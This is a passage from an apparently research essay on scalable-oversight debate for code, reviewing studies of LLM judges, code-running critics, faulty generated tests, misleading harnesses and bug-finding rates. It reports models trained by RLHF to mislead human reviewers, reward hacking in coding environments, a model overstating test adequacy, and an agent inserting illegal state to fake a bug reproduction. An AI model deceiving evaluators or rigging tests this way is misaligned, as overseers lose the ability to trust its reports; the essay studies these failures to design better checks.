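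Llama made 19 of the procedure's 21 wrong rejections of good patches, and it made them without a decisive run. The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases, and the other 85 went to Llama. So the high over-rejection mainly shows what happens when a weak judge has to decide without a decisive run.

A failing test was stronger evidence than a passing one, which is the difference Dijkstra described. When a generated test failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, but when the test passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time. In one Django case, the patch got the one required behaviour covered by the test right, but the official tests rejected it because of the others.

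These percentages are less impressive given that about 70% of the patches that changed something were defective. If the tested patches were typical, a failing test raised the probability of a defect from around 70% to 82%, and a passing test barely shifted it. About 15 of the 36 cases that the early steps settled were submissions that changed nothing, so the two percentages rest on roughly twenty tests. With so few tests, even the increase to 82% could be partly luck.

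A debater's test could be better than the generated tests here, because the debater would choose its strongest one and an opponent would attack it. It could also be worse, because the debater, unlike the test generator, has a stake in the result.

### Critics that can run code

The experiments so far ask what a judge does with evidence. Running code also changes what a critic claims in the first place.

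When debaters don't have to support their claims with evidence, a confident reply can be enough to end an argument. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one model reviewed code changes and a second model criticised the review, until the two agreed. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug.

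Qiu and Gill then changed the rules so that a critic who disagrees has to say whether it can cite code that contradicts the review. If it can't, the reviewer has to find code that settles the question, whichever side it supports. On 100 real code changes, the score for matching human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer working alone. They revised the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on new material may be smaller. Nobody ran the code, and the only change was that both sides had to point to something checkable.

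Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, went further and let the critic run code. A generator reads a messy table and proposes a list of operations to clean it, such as putting all dates in one format. A critic challenges the list, and the generator revises it. They call this debate, but there is no judge, because the generator decides what to do about the criticism. The score is the share of proposed operations that refer to columns that exist in the table.

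| Arrangement | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.814 | 0.907 |
| Generator alone, able to run code to check its own work | 0.801 | not tested |
| Critic that can only write | 0.743 | 0.793 |
| Critic that can run code on the table | 0.817 | 0.930 |
| Critic that can run code, generator acts only on criticism that cites data | 0.867 | not tested |

Claude did worse with a critic that could only write than with no critic. It agreed with 95% of the critic's objections, and about half of the operations it added in response addressed problems that didn't exist. When the critic could also query the table, Claude did about as well as with no critic. It clearly improved only when it also ignored criticism that cited no evidence from the data, which cut its agreement rate to 60%.

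Running code did not help the generator when it worked alone. Parmar and colleagues argue that a model checking its own work tends to miss the same things twice, so a separate opponent is essential. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the best arrangement added both an opponent and a rule about evidence, and they did not test that rule on a generator checking itself. The score is also narrow, since an operation can name a real column and still do the wrong thing to it.

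Their explanation of when criticism helps is useful for judges too. Let g be the share of outputs that were right to begin with, c the probability that the critic assesses an output correctly, and r the probability that a justified objection leads to a correct repair. If the generator follows every objection, criticism helps when

(1 − g) · c · r > g · (1 − c).

The left side is the share of wrong outputs that criticism corrects, and the right side is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. For the critic that could only write, Parmar and colleagues estimate g at 0.81, c at 0.48 and r at about 0.2. This makes the left side about 0.02 and the right side about 0.42, so criticism should hurt. It did, but by 7 points, far less than 40, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size.

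A verdict is easier to repair than a list of operations. Once the judge knows that "accept" was wrong, the repair is "reject", so r is 1. The condition then reduces to c > g, meaning the critic has to be right more often than the judge would be alone. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that critics in their debates helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Running code should raise c, because a critic can test an objection before making it. That is a prediction from the formula, and no experiment with a separate judge has tested it.

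### How people judge code by running it

Human judges seem to respond to debate differently from models. Carro and colleagues had people answer questions about ten scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life, before and after reading a debate. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and didn't improve after consultancy. Among the models that judged without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The models started with much higher accuracy than the people, so they had less room to improve. The debates used words alone, and more than 40% of the people's answers were still wrong afterward.

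In two early pilots, models debated which of two outputs a short function would return, and five people who had never programmed judged the debates. The researchers stopped because the models argued so badly for wrong answers that it wasn't hard to convince the judges of the right ones. In the second pilot, each debater received a record of the program's run, but the dishonest debater's copy contained false values, and the judges had no verified record to compare it with.

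Studies without debaters suggest that people benefit from seeing what a program does. In the TiCoder study described earlier, developers who could judge individual test cases did far better than those who couldn't. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), some of the 17 participants used an editor that continuously displayed the values a program computes. They were less likely to trust an AI assistant's code too much or too little, and they found some kinds of code easier to check. The group was small, but the result fits the idea that seeing run-time values spares people the difficulty of imagining them. A person reading the shop's checkout code has to picture what happens at 2.5 seconds, whereas a display would show two charges.

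People can run a program and still misjudge it if they choose the wrong tests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce what raters approve of. People had limited time to judge whether programs were correct, and they could write and run their own tests. After the model was trained this way, people accepted its incorrect programs about 18 percentage points more often, although it had become no better at the task. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests people thought to write.

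The models in these studies are old, but the problem is likely to get worse as models become better at anticipating a reviewer's tests. This is also a good reason to have an opponent, because a critic who succeeds only by finding a failure has a reason to look beyond the few obvious inputs that a hurried reviewer tries.

### A few checks can make things worse

Reruns take time and money, so a judge may be able to order only a few. In a small experiment from 2026, this kind of limited checking made judges worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. Both used a description that the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another model that had the description whether the text supported a particular claim, but only a limited number of times.

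| Questions allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The figures for up to five questions come from 318 debates each, and the last row from only 39. With no questions, the judge relied entirely on the arguments and was usually right. With one or two questions, it had a few solid facts and relied on them too much.

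This happened in two ways in the transcripts. Sometimes the judge asked about a true claim from the honest debater and was told "no". For example, it asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the correct reply was that the text didn't address the question. This error caused about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. The 8B judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, was told "yes", and concluded that this debater was right.

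Both mistakes can also occur in a debate about running code. In the double-charge case, the first debater could submit ten runs in which the payment service replies after half a second and the customer pays once. The neutral party would reproduce all ten, but none would show what happens when the reply takes 2.5 seconds. A weak judge might still be swayed by ten confirmed results against one. The protocol can limit this by requiring each run to address the failure in dispute.

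The false "no" is harder to prevent. A rerun on a neutral machine avoids the misreadings a language model can make, but it may fail to reproduce a real fault. For instance, the machine might handle messages in a slightly different order, so that the second request never goes out. A judge who sees only "not reproduced" may take it as confirmation that no order is ever charged twice. The record should show whether the reply was held back for 2.5 seconds and whether the checkout service sent its second request, because without both events the rerun hasn't tested the challenger's claim.

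## How often is the failing test itself wrong, and what catches it?

Language models often write tests that fail on correct code. In three studies from 2026, none of which involved a debate, between 28% and 62% of the generated tests did so. In a debate, each of those failures would be a false counterexample. Rerunning a wrong test rarely exposes it, because most wrong tests fail every time. Running the test on a version of the code that both sides accept as correct helps much more, but disputes about new code often have no such version.

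### How many generated tests fail on correct code?

Training environments for coding models reward a bug fix when it passes a set of tests, but some wrong fixes also pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tried to close such gaps by having Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests. Each new test was run on the project's own fix, which serves as the correct answer, and 65 of the 105 tests that ran to a result (62%) failed. The tests cover only 11 tasks, and the model tried again after each failure, so a few awkward tasks may account for many of the 65.

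Reading the tests was not a reliable way to check them. Rajan had a model read each test and predict whether it would accept the correct fix and reject the wrong one. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right. Another 14 of the approved tests failed on the correct fix, and 16 passed on both fixes, so they couldn't distinguish between them. In one version of the experiment, the model reported that 7 of 8 weak tasks now had adequate tests, but running the tests confirmed only 1. A judge who reads a challenger's test is in a similar position, though an opponent could point out mistakes.

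People write faulty tests too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, screened by professional developers before release. Rajan cites a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the easier tasks, but the roughly 82 hard tasks with faulty tests alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

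Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied tests that copy a program's existing faults. They took 145 past changes to three Python libraries and inserted small faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for each faulty version without seeing the correct one, and they ran every test on both versions.

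| Result of the test | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | Finds the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | Copies the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on both | Gets something else wrong | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Passes on both | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |

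Together, the tests that copy the fault and the tests that fail on both versions make up 28% to 54% of the total, and all of them fail on correct code. Only about one in nine of the tests that failed on a faulty version had found its fault, which is far worse than the 82% in the code-review study by Guo and colleagues. This is partly because Charoosaei and colleagues asked the model for tests that pass on the code it was given, so the failing tests were those it couldn't repair in six attempts. A debater looking for faults would instead aim for tests that fail on that code.

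A test that copies a fault from the code can mislead a judge in two ways. In one SciPy case, the inserted fault reversed a check, so that an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. The test passes on the faulty code, so a defender could submit it as evidence for that code. Once somebody corrects the code, the test fails, and a challenger could present that failure as a counterexample to the corrected version. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 such tests through later changes to the libraries, and 83% to 91% still accepted the fault at the end. A test therefore isn't trustworthy just because it has been in a project for a long time.

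Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 write tests for six Java projects. About 20% of the tests didn't compile, and almost 43% failed when run. The study used the projects' code as it stood, so a few of these failures may be real bugs. These models are far behind today's best, and Rajan's test writer is also an old model, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

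Even a much lower error rate would matter in a debate, because a challenger can write many tests and submit only the one that fails. If each test independently has a 28% chance of failing on correct code, ten tests give a 96% chance of at least one failure. At a 5% error rate, the chance is still 40%. Tests by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the true figures are lower, but a challenger who keeps writing tests will often have a false failure to submit.

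### What makes a test wrong?

The most common mistake is a wrong expected result. In *NEXUS*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests for short programming problems from seven benchmarks and examined each wrong test by hand. On six of the benchmarks, wrong expected outputs accounted for 80% to 91% of the errors. Invalid inputs never accounted for more than about 20%. In one of Rajan's examples, a Django function turns characters such as "<" into codes that a browser can display safely, but the model's test required it to turn the codes back into characters.

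A forbidden input is one the artifact doesn't have to handle. Another of Rajan's tests passed the same named argument to a function twice. Python rejects such a call before the function starts, so the failure gives no information about the function.

A broken environment can cause tests to run on the wrong code. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a code change that fitted and ran the tests anyway. Another looked up incorrect fixes by their position in a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 incorrect fixes that the new tests targeted were not the intended ones. Neither script reported an error.

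Timing can also make a correct program fail a test. Suppose a test for the shop checks the card network's records one second after placing an order and requires exactly one charge. On a busy machine, the charge may take 1.2 seconds to appear, so the test fails even though the customer pays exactly once.

### Faults that come from the harness

False counterexamples are hardest to recognise when the test harness itself creates the fault, because the program really does misbehave. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, using AI-written bug reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The curl developers had rejected the reports and publicly listed them as "AI slop".

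One reporter warned that copying a long string into a 40-byte buffer could overflow it. The code checks the string's length just before copying, so this can't happen in curl. But the string and its length come from another function, which a harness can replace with a fake. The fake returns 40 characters without the marker that ends a string, and gives the length as 20. The check passes, the copy runs past the end of the buffer, and a memory checker correctly reports an overflow.

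Liu and colleagues describe this with a definition. Let f be a piece of code taken from a larger program. A completion of f is a whole program that contains f, and M(f) is the set of completions that count as admissible. A claim that f has a bug is then true if

there is some C in M(f) such that C shows the bug.

The report about the buffer is true if M(f) contains every program that compiles, but false if it contains only programs whose functions return proper strings and correct lengths. The two sides can agree on everything that happened in the run and still disagree about M(f). In a debate, that disagreement is about whether the harness behaves like the real setting.

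To see how often this matters, they had GPT-5.4 try to build a harness for each claim in at most three rounds. They used the curl reports and false claims about solutions to programming-contest problems. The table counts the false claims for which the model produced a failing run.

| False claims | Any harness that compiles | Harness the model considers plausible | Plausible harness, after researchers add missing assumptions |
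|---|---|---|---|
| 12 curl reports | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 claims about contest programs | 9 | 7 | 0 |

So a failing run is weak evidence if the challenger may use any harness. The model also found a plausible harness for 43 of 50 real vulnerabilities. If half of all claims are true, and true claims lead to failing runs as often as the real vulnerabilities did and false claims as often as the curl reports did, a failing run in a plausible harness raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 72%. A failing run in an arbitrary harness raises it to at most 55%, even if every true claim leads to one. The samples are too small for precise figures, but the difference is large.

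Four false curl reports survived the plausibility instruction because the model couldn't know certain facts about curl and the systems it runs on. One harness used a one-byte buffer and called a function twice that writes a character and advances without checking for space. In curl, the calling code checks for space first. Another harness ran a function in two threads at once, which curl never does. A third used a wider number type for the time than any real system does. Once the researchers added the missing assumption to the instructions, the model found no harness for any of the false claims. This result overstates how well the fix would work in a debate, because the researchers wrote the additions after they knew why the claims were false, while a defender would have to think of them.

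### Five checks before a run counts

A judge shouldn't have to find all these mistakes unaided. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing programs that have already passed a benchmark's official tests. The system puts suspected faults through several checks. An AI agent looks for requirements the program may break, and for each problem it reports, it must write a test that fails on the program. If it can't, its instructions tell it to downgrade the problem to a note, which it may not rate as serious. In a debate, a similar rule would let a challenger mention a fault it hasn't demonstrated, but not present it as a counterexample.

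**Rerunning the test in a fixed environment** takes less work than the other checks and catches invented results, faults in the debater's own setup, and some unstable tests. TestJack's agent runs suspicious test suites three times with the network switched off. Reruns don't catch a wrong expected result or a harness that creates the fault. Rajan ran the 65 faulty tests in the environments prepared for their tasks, and they failed there too.

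When a failure is intermittent, the neutral party has to record more than the number of failures. A double charge is still a bug even if it's rare, so the judge can't discard failures just because they don't repeat. For the slow test machine, the record would show one charge arriving after 1.2 seconds, so the judge could see that the test checked too early.

One way to catch a faulty test is to run it on a version that both sides accept as correct, such as the previous release or, in a benchmark, the official solution. If the test fails there too, its failure shows nothing about the disputed version. This check rejected all 65 of Rajan's faulty tests.

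A test can pass this check and still be unfair, because the trusted version may include choices that nobody required. In one of TestJack's tasks, the program needed a flag showing whether a log window is following its newest entries. The instructions didn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off. The official solution sets it to false and all 30 audited programs set it to true, so a test that required false passed on the official solution and failed on all 30 programs.

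A misleading harness can also fail on the current code and pass on a changed version. The report about curl's buffer recommended a copying function that takes a length limit. Code with that change would probably handle the fake string without failing, so a challenger could present it as a fix. The comparison would look convincing, although the current code has no fault.

If no trusted version of the program exists, a model can write one from the problem description. Huang and colleagues do this, then run the proposed tests on the new program and revise the tests that fail. With GPT-4.1-mini, their full method got 58% of expected results right on a set of contest problems, against 46% for the best earlier method. A wrong test still passes if the new program rests on the same misreading of the description, and the revision may spoil a correct test if the program is wrong.

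TestJack's agent shrinks the failing inputs it finds by random search to small examples. For the shop, that might mean cutting an order of 40 items in three currencies down to one item and one late reply. Shrinking removes settings unrelated to the failure and makes a forbidden input easier to notice, but it doesn't help catch a wrong expected result. It can also change the cause of the failure, as when it removes the customer's card number and the order fails for that reason instead. The neutral party therefore needs to check that the smaller input produces the same failure.

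One way to catch a wrong test is to trace its expected result to the specification. In TestJack, a second agent compares each test with the written instructions and rejects tests that check for something the instructions don't require, such as the exact wording of an error message. This check addresses the most common cause of wrong tests, but it depends on how the agent interprets the instructions.

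When the instructions only imply a requirement, Yao and colleagues check how many of the audited programs meet it. If most models' programs don't, they blame the instructions and don't count the failure against any program. They count a failure against an explicit requirement however many models miss it. The rule handles the log window sensibly, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can also excuse a mistake most models share. A debate usually has only one artifact, so the neutral party would need to commission others before applying the rule.

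Results can vary widely with how strictly this check is done. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the programs that had passed the official tests of DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Rajan examined 1,344 passing programs from a slightly later version of the benchmark and found that 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the official solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models that read the evidence separately both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344. The studies used different programs and different rules for confirming a fault, and both left the final judgment to models, so it's unclear which figure is closer to the truth. The runs in both studies took place as described, and the large gap probably comes mostly from how each study decided which differences matter.

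**The defender should be able to answer with a run.** The defender usually knows the artifact best and can often show what is missing from the harness. In the buffer case, the defender would replace the fake function with curl's real one and run the same input, and the overflow would disappear. The earlier checks could all miss this harness fault, since the failure is reproducible, a "fixed" version passes, the input is small, and nobody disputes that a program shouldn't write outside its buffer.

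The reply depends on the defender, who may not notice the fake function. A defender can also build a harness that is too easy to pass, such as one whose relay always delivers the payment reply within a second. The neutral party should therefore list every component that differs between the two harnesses. The judge can then ask about this short list instead of the whole codebase.

### Checks against a formal specification

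Some of these checks can be automated when the specification is formal. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies each proof. One component, called a judge (unrelated to the judge in a debate), tries to find inputs on which newly written code fails. It runs the code only on inputs that satisfy the precondition, a formal statement of which inputs the code must handle, and checks each output against the postcondition, a formal statement of which results are acceptable.

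In the notation used earlier, the precondition defines the set D and the postcondition defines S, so forbidden inputs never reach the code and nobody has to guess the expected result. For the shop, the precondition could be that the payment service replies within 3 seconds, and the postcondition that the customer pays at most once. The 2.5-second delay would then be allowed, but a 40-second delay would not.

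Maestro's judge can miss a fault in the code, but the fault may be found when other agents try to prove the code correct. An agent that believes a statement is false must return a counterexample that it has checked in Lean. If the code is wrong, the coordinating agent sends the counterexample back so that the code can be repaired. If a proof step is wrong, the coordinator changes that step. The counterexample therefore helps to identify why a proof could not be completed. Every check takes the specification as given, so a mistake in it affects them all.

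The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) applies a similar idea to tools that look for violations of a specification. A tool that reports a violation must also submit a violation witness, a machine-readable description of how the program reaches the failure. The report earns points only if a separate validation tool confirms the witness. Some validators turn the witness into an executable test, while others reanalyse the program along the path it describes.

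Confirming a claim with an independent tool protects against bugs in the tool that made it. It helps less with disputes about the specification or the setting, because the organisers fix the program, the property and the input rules before the competition starts. Debaters who want the same benefit would have to agree on these things before either submits a run.

### What strict admission shuts out

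Every check that rejects false counterexamples also rejects some true ones. Liu and colleagues' system produced no failing run for 7 of the 50 real vulnerabilities. They attribute these misses mainly to practical limits of the search, which was limited to three rounds and started from only the affected function and a description of the bug. A longer search would probably have found failing runs for some of them.

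Rajan's figures are similar. In records used to train a coding model, Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that passed on the correct fix and failed on the wrong one. For the other 34, about 10%, no test did both. Models also judged these fixes to be wrong, so some of the 34 may be harmless.

Both figures probably understate the loss for global flaws. The vulnerabilities in Liu and colleagues' study were tied to particular functions, and the system was told where to look. A challenger needs both services to demonstrate the double charge. If the payment provider refuses to supply a test copy, the challenger may be right but have no admissible evidence to submit.

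The trusted-version check can discard a sound test. Yao and colleagues point out that this happens in their system when an official solution lacks a required behaviour, because a sound test for that behaviour fails on it. The same would happen in the shop if last month's release also charged some customers twice. The challenger's test would fail on both releases, and a strict rule would treat it as broken. A better rule would let the challenger argue that the trusted version is faulty too, citing the sentence "each order results in at most one charge" as evidence.

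A debate can also require stronger evidence when the verdict has larger consequences. If the judge's verdict would block a release or permanently mark an artifact as unsafe, it makes sense to insist on all five checks. If the verdict only decides whether an engineer spends an hour investigating, a reproduced run with a plausible harness may be enough. The engineer would sometimes waste the hour, but fewer real faults would go uninvestigated for lack of a perfect test.

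## Can debaters find the failing run, and what follows if they find none?

Models can now often find an input that breaks a short program, but in a whole repository they miss most of the bugs that its maintainers go on to fix. So a challenger's failed search usually makes a flaw only a little less likely. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one, which is hard to measure. In all the measurements below, models searched without an opponent or a judge. The results indicate what a debater could bring to a debate, but nobody seems to have tested how such a debate would turn out.

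### How each search works

An integration test finds only a failure that its author already suspects. To catch the double charge with one, the debater must think of delaying the reply. The judge gets one named scenario with one expected result, which is about as easy to read as this kind of evidence can be.

In property-based testing, a program chooses the scenarios. The debater writes a rule that should hold for every input, such as "no order leads to more than one charge", and a generator that produces random inputs. A tool then runs the artifact on thousands of these inputs and checks the rule each time. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes how Amazon's engineers used this method throughout the development of ShardStore, a component of the company's S3 storage service. They combined it with simulated hardware failures and a step that automatically shrinks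 failing inputs. With such a step, the judge gets a rule and one small input that breaks it. The generator matters as much as the rule, though. If it varies the contents of the shop's orders but never the delay of a reply, it will miss a double charge that happens only when a reply is late.

A failure that depends on timing may also disappear when the neutral party reruns the test. Deterministic simulation avoids this by running the whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls timing, message order and every other source of randomness, so the same settings always produce the same run. According to Brooker and Desai, test authors can specify the orderings that interest them, or have the simulator try random orderings or all of them.

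A coverage-guided fuzzer needs less from the debater. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) describes running the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. AFL starts from an existing file, changes random parts of it and runs the program on the result. Extra code in the program records which path each input takes, so AFL can keep the inputs that reach new paths and change those further. If a memory checker then stops the program, the judge gets the input file and the crash it caused.

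Code coverage does little to guide a fuzzer to the double charge. An order whose first request gets lost exercises the retry code, and every ordinary order exercises the charging code. Charging one order twice therefore runs no new code, and nothing crashes. A fuzzer needs a better test oracle for faults like this. Brooker and Desai describe one for a database that splits its data across several machines. Engineers generated random queries, ran them on both the split database and an ordinary one, and compared the answers. A fault in how the machines work together shows up as one query with two different answers, which a judge can understand without knowing how the database works.

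A model checker works on a description of the system, so the debater has to write that description first. In TLA+, a widely used specification language, the description consists of variables, a starting state and the actions that can change the variables. For the shop, the variables could record which requests are waiting and how many times each order has been charged. The actions would be sending a request, timing out and sending it again, and charging the card for a waiting request. The debater also adds an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, which here would be that no order is charged more than once.

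The checker applies every possible action to the starting state, then every possible action to each resulting state, and so on. For the shop, it would return the four-action trace of the double charge described earlier. No shorter trace exists, because the checker would have found it first.

The best-known use of this method is at Amazon. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how an engineer checked the design of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. He had already run long tests with simulated network failures and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification of the design in a couple of weeks. A checker running on ten machines found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest trace that showed the bug had 35 high-level steps. Design reviews,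 code reviews and tests had all missed the bug.

A weak judge would struggle to follow a 35-step trace, but a program can confirm that the specification allows each step and that the last state breaks the invariant. The judge then has to decide whether the specification describes the real system. Amazon's engineers answer "we do not know" to the question of how anyone knows that the code implements the checked design. A trace therefore refutes a claim about the design, but to refute a claim about the code, the debater still has to make the real system take the same steps.

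### When models write the specification

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that writing a specification of a large system by hand took them months in earlier work. Their new tool, Specula, has coding agents write the specification from the system's code, comments and history of reported problems.

1. The agents list invariants and cite a piece of code, a bug report or a document as evidence for each.
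2. They write a TLA+ model of the parts of the system that matter to those invariants, and then smaller models for scenarios that look risky.
3. They record runs of the real system and check that the model allows each of them. This catches a model that leaves out real behaviour.
4. A model checker searches the models for violations. This also helps to catch a model that allows too much, because such a model tends to break invariants that the real system keeps.
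5. For each violation, an agent writes a test that forces the real system through the same steps, mostly by adding pauses. The agent may not insert an illegal state or change the system's logic.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 that Cheng and colleagues reported. Model checking exposed 200 of the bugs. The median trace had 9 steps, and 90% of traces had at most 18. These lengths aren't directly comparable with the 35 steps at Amazon, because one step in Specula's small models can represent a whole process, such as several servers electing a new leader.

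The last step matters most for a debate, because a judge who accepted the raw traces as counterexamples to the code would have been wrong about half the time. Of the violations that reached this step, 47.5% turned out to be real bugs. For another 48.8%, the agents concluded from evidence in the system that the model or the invariant was wrong.

The database MongoDB shows how an invariant can be wrong. Textbook designs require a server to report data as committed only when most servers have it on disk. MongoDB's developers deliberately relaxed this rule to make writes faster, so a server can report a commit when most servers have the data in memory. An agent that checked the textbook rule would immediately find a violation, although the system does what its developers intended. Specula found the weaker rule in the project's revision history.

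The model behind the agents makes a large difference. Cheng and colleagues compared several arrangements on the same five systems.

| Arrangement | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with ordinary TLA+ tools | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without special tools | 2 |

With Sonnet, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction step. For 33 of them, the agent tried to reproduce the bug, failed, and reported that it wasn't real. For the other six, it broke its instructions and inserted an illegal state into the running system, which made the test appear to reproduce the bug. A debater who wants to win has a stronger motive to do this, so the neutral party should check whether a submitted test writes directly to the system's internal state.

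Price is unlikely to keep debaters from searching this way, since Specula took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 per system. But nobody knows how many bugs the 48 systems contain, so we can't tell from these results what share Specula misses.

### How often do models find a fault that is there?

Researchers need programs with known faults to measure a miss rate. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong solutions to programming-contest problems. A model reads the problem and the wrong solution, then writes a program that prints an input. The input counts as a counterexample if it is valid and the wrong solution's output differs from a correct solution's.

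OpenAI's o3-mini did best, at about 9%, although Sinha and colleagues estimated from contest ratings that it could solve almost half of the problems itself. Neither letting models run code up to ten times nor showing them a correct solution made much difference. Sinha and colleagues made the set deliberately hard by removing every program that a minute of random testing could break and preferring programs that had passed the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them.

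A year later, results on a similar task were much better. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong solutions that had passed one benchmark's tests but failed the official ones. Their system first tests its own rules for which inputs and outputs are valid, then generates inputs in several ways and lets the model revise its attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 found failing inputs for 64.8% of the programs, GPT-5-Mini for 51.4% and Gemini 3 Flash for 35.7%. Experts checked 600 of the resulting inputs and found that all were valid and triggered real failures.

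The rise from 9% to 65% overstates the progress, because the tasks differ. CodeHacker counts crashes and programs that run too long or use too much memory, while REFUTE includes only wrong answers. CodeHacker also kept programs that random testing might break. Comparisons within CodeHacker are more reliable. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.8% without a reasoning phase, whereas removing any one part of the system lowered GPT-5-Mini's rate by at most 5 percentage points. So the model's ability seems to matter more than the tools around it.

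Unlike a contest program, a codebase under debate does not come with a single file, a precise specification and a known fault. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the codebase setting. It uses 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025, and the 2,457 bugs already in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents searched the old versions without access to the later history. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8% of the bugs at a cost of $1,185.

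It reached that rate only because the researchers divided each repository into small groups of files and started a separate session for each group. Two models simply told to search the whole repository found less than 1% of the bugs. An agent that relied on property-based testing also found less than 1% of the Python bugs, though it reported only 97 findings, against 1,412 for the main method with the same model. A manual check rejected 12 of 100 reference bugs, so some "missed" bugs may not be bugs, and the true rates may be slightly higher.

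Most of the agents' findings were real, even when they matched none of the 2,457 bugs. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models review 100 findings from each of nine models and told the panel to write a demonstration that triggers the bug with realistic user input. The panel judged about 85% of the findings valid, ranging from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both had decided.

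The agents' findings differ in kind from the bugs that maintainers fix.

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Mishandled edge value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing code for a kind of input the program supports | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
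| Appears only in a particular environment | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Appears only with certain timing, concurrency or load | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Appears only when a person uses the interface or looks at the output | 3.8% | 0.7% |

The first four rows classify bugs by cause and the last three by what makes them appear. Agents more often report faults that a reader can spot in a single expression than faults that depend on where and how the program runs. Global flaws are more likely to be of the second kind. Paina and colleagues also left out repositories that depend on outside services, so the benchmark contains hardly any faults like the double charge, which arise between separately deployed systems. Agents may well find less than 20.8% of those.

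These results suggest that a challenger can refute a broad claim far more easily than a narrow one. If the first debater claims that a repository has no bugs, the challenger will almost always win, because the best configuration reported more than 400 findings per repository and most were probably valid. That win would mean little, since Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least a decade. If the first debater claims instead that no order is ever charged twice, the challenger has to find one particular flaw, and a success rate of about one in five is a more relevant guide.

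### What does an empty-handed search prove?

Suppose 300 of 1,000 artifacts have the flaw in dispute. A challenger whose search finds such a flaw 20% of the time will expose 60 of them and miss 240. Searches of the 700 sound artifacts also find nothing. The judge therefore sees 940 searches that find nothing, and the flaw is present in 240 of those cases. A search that finds nothing thus lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 25%.

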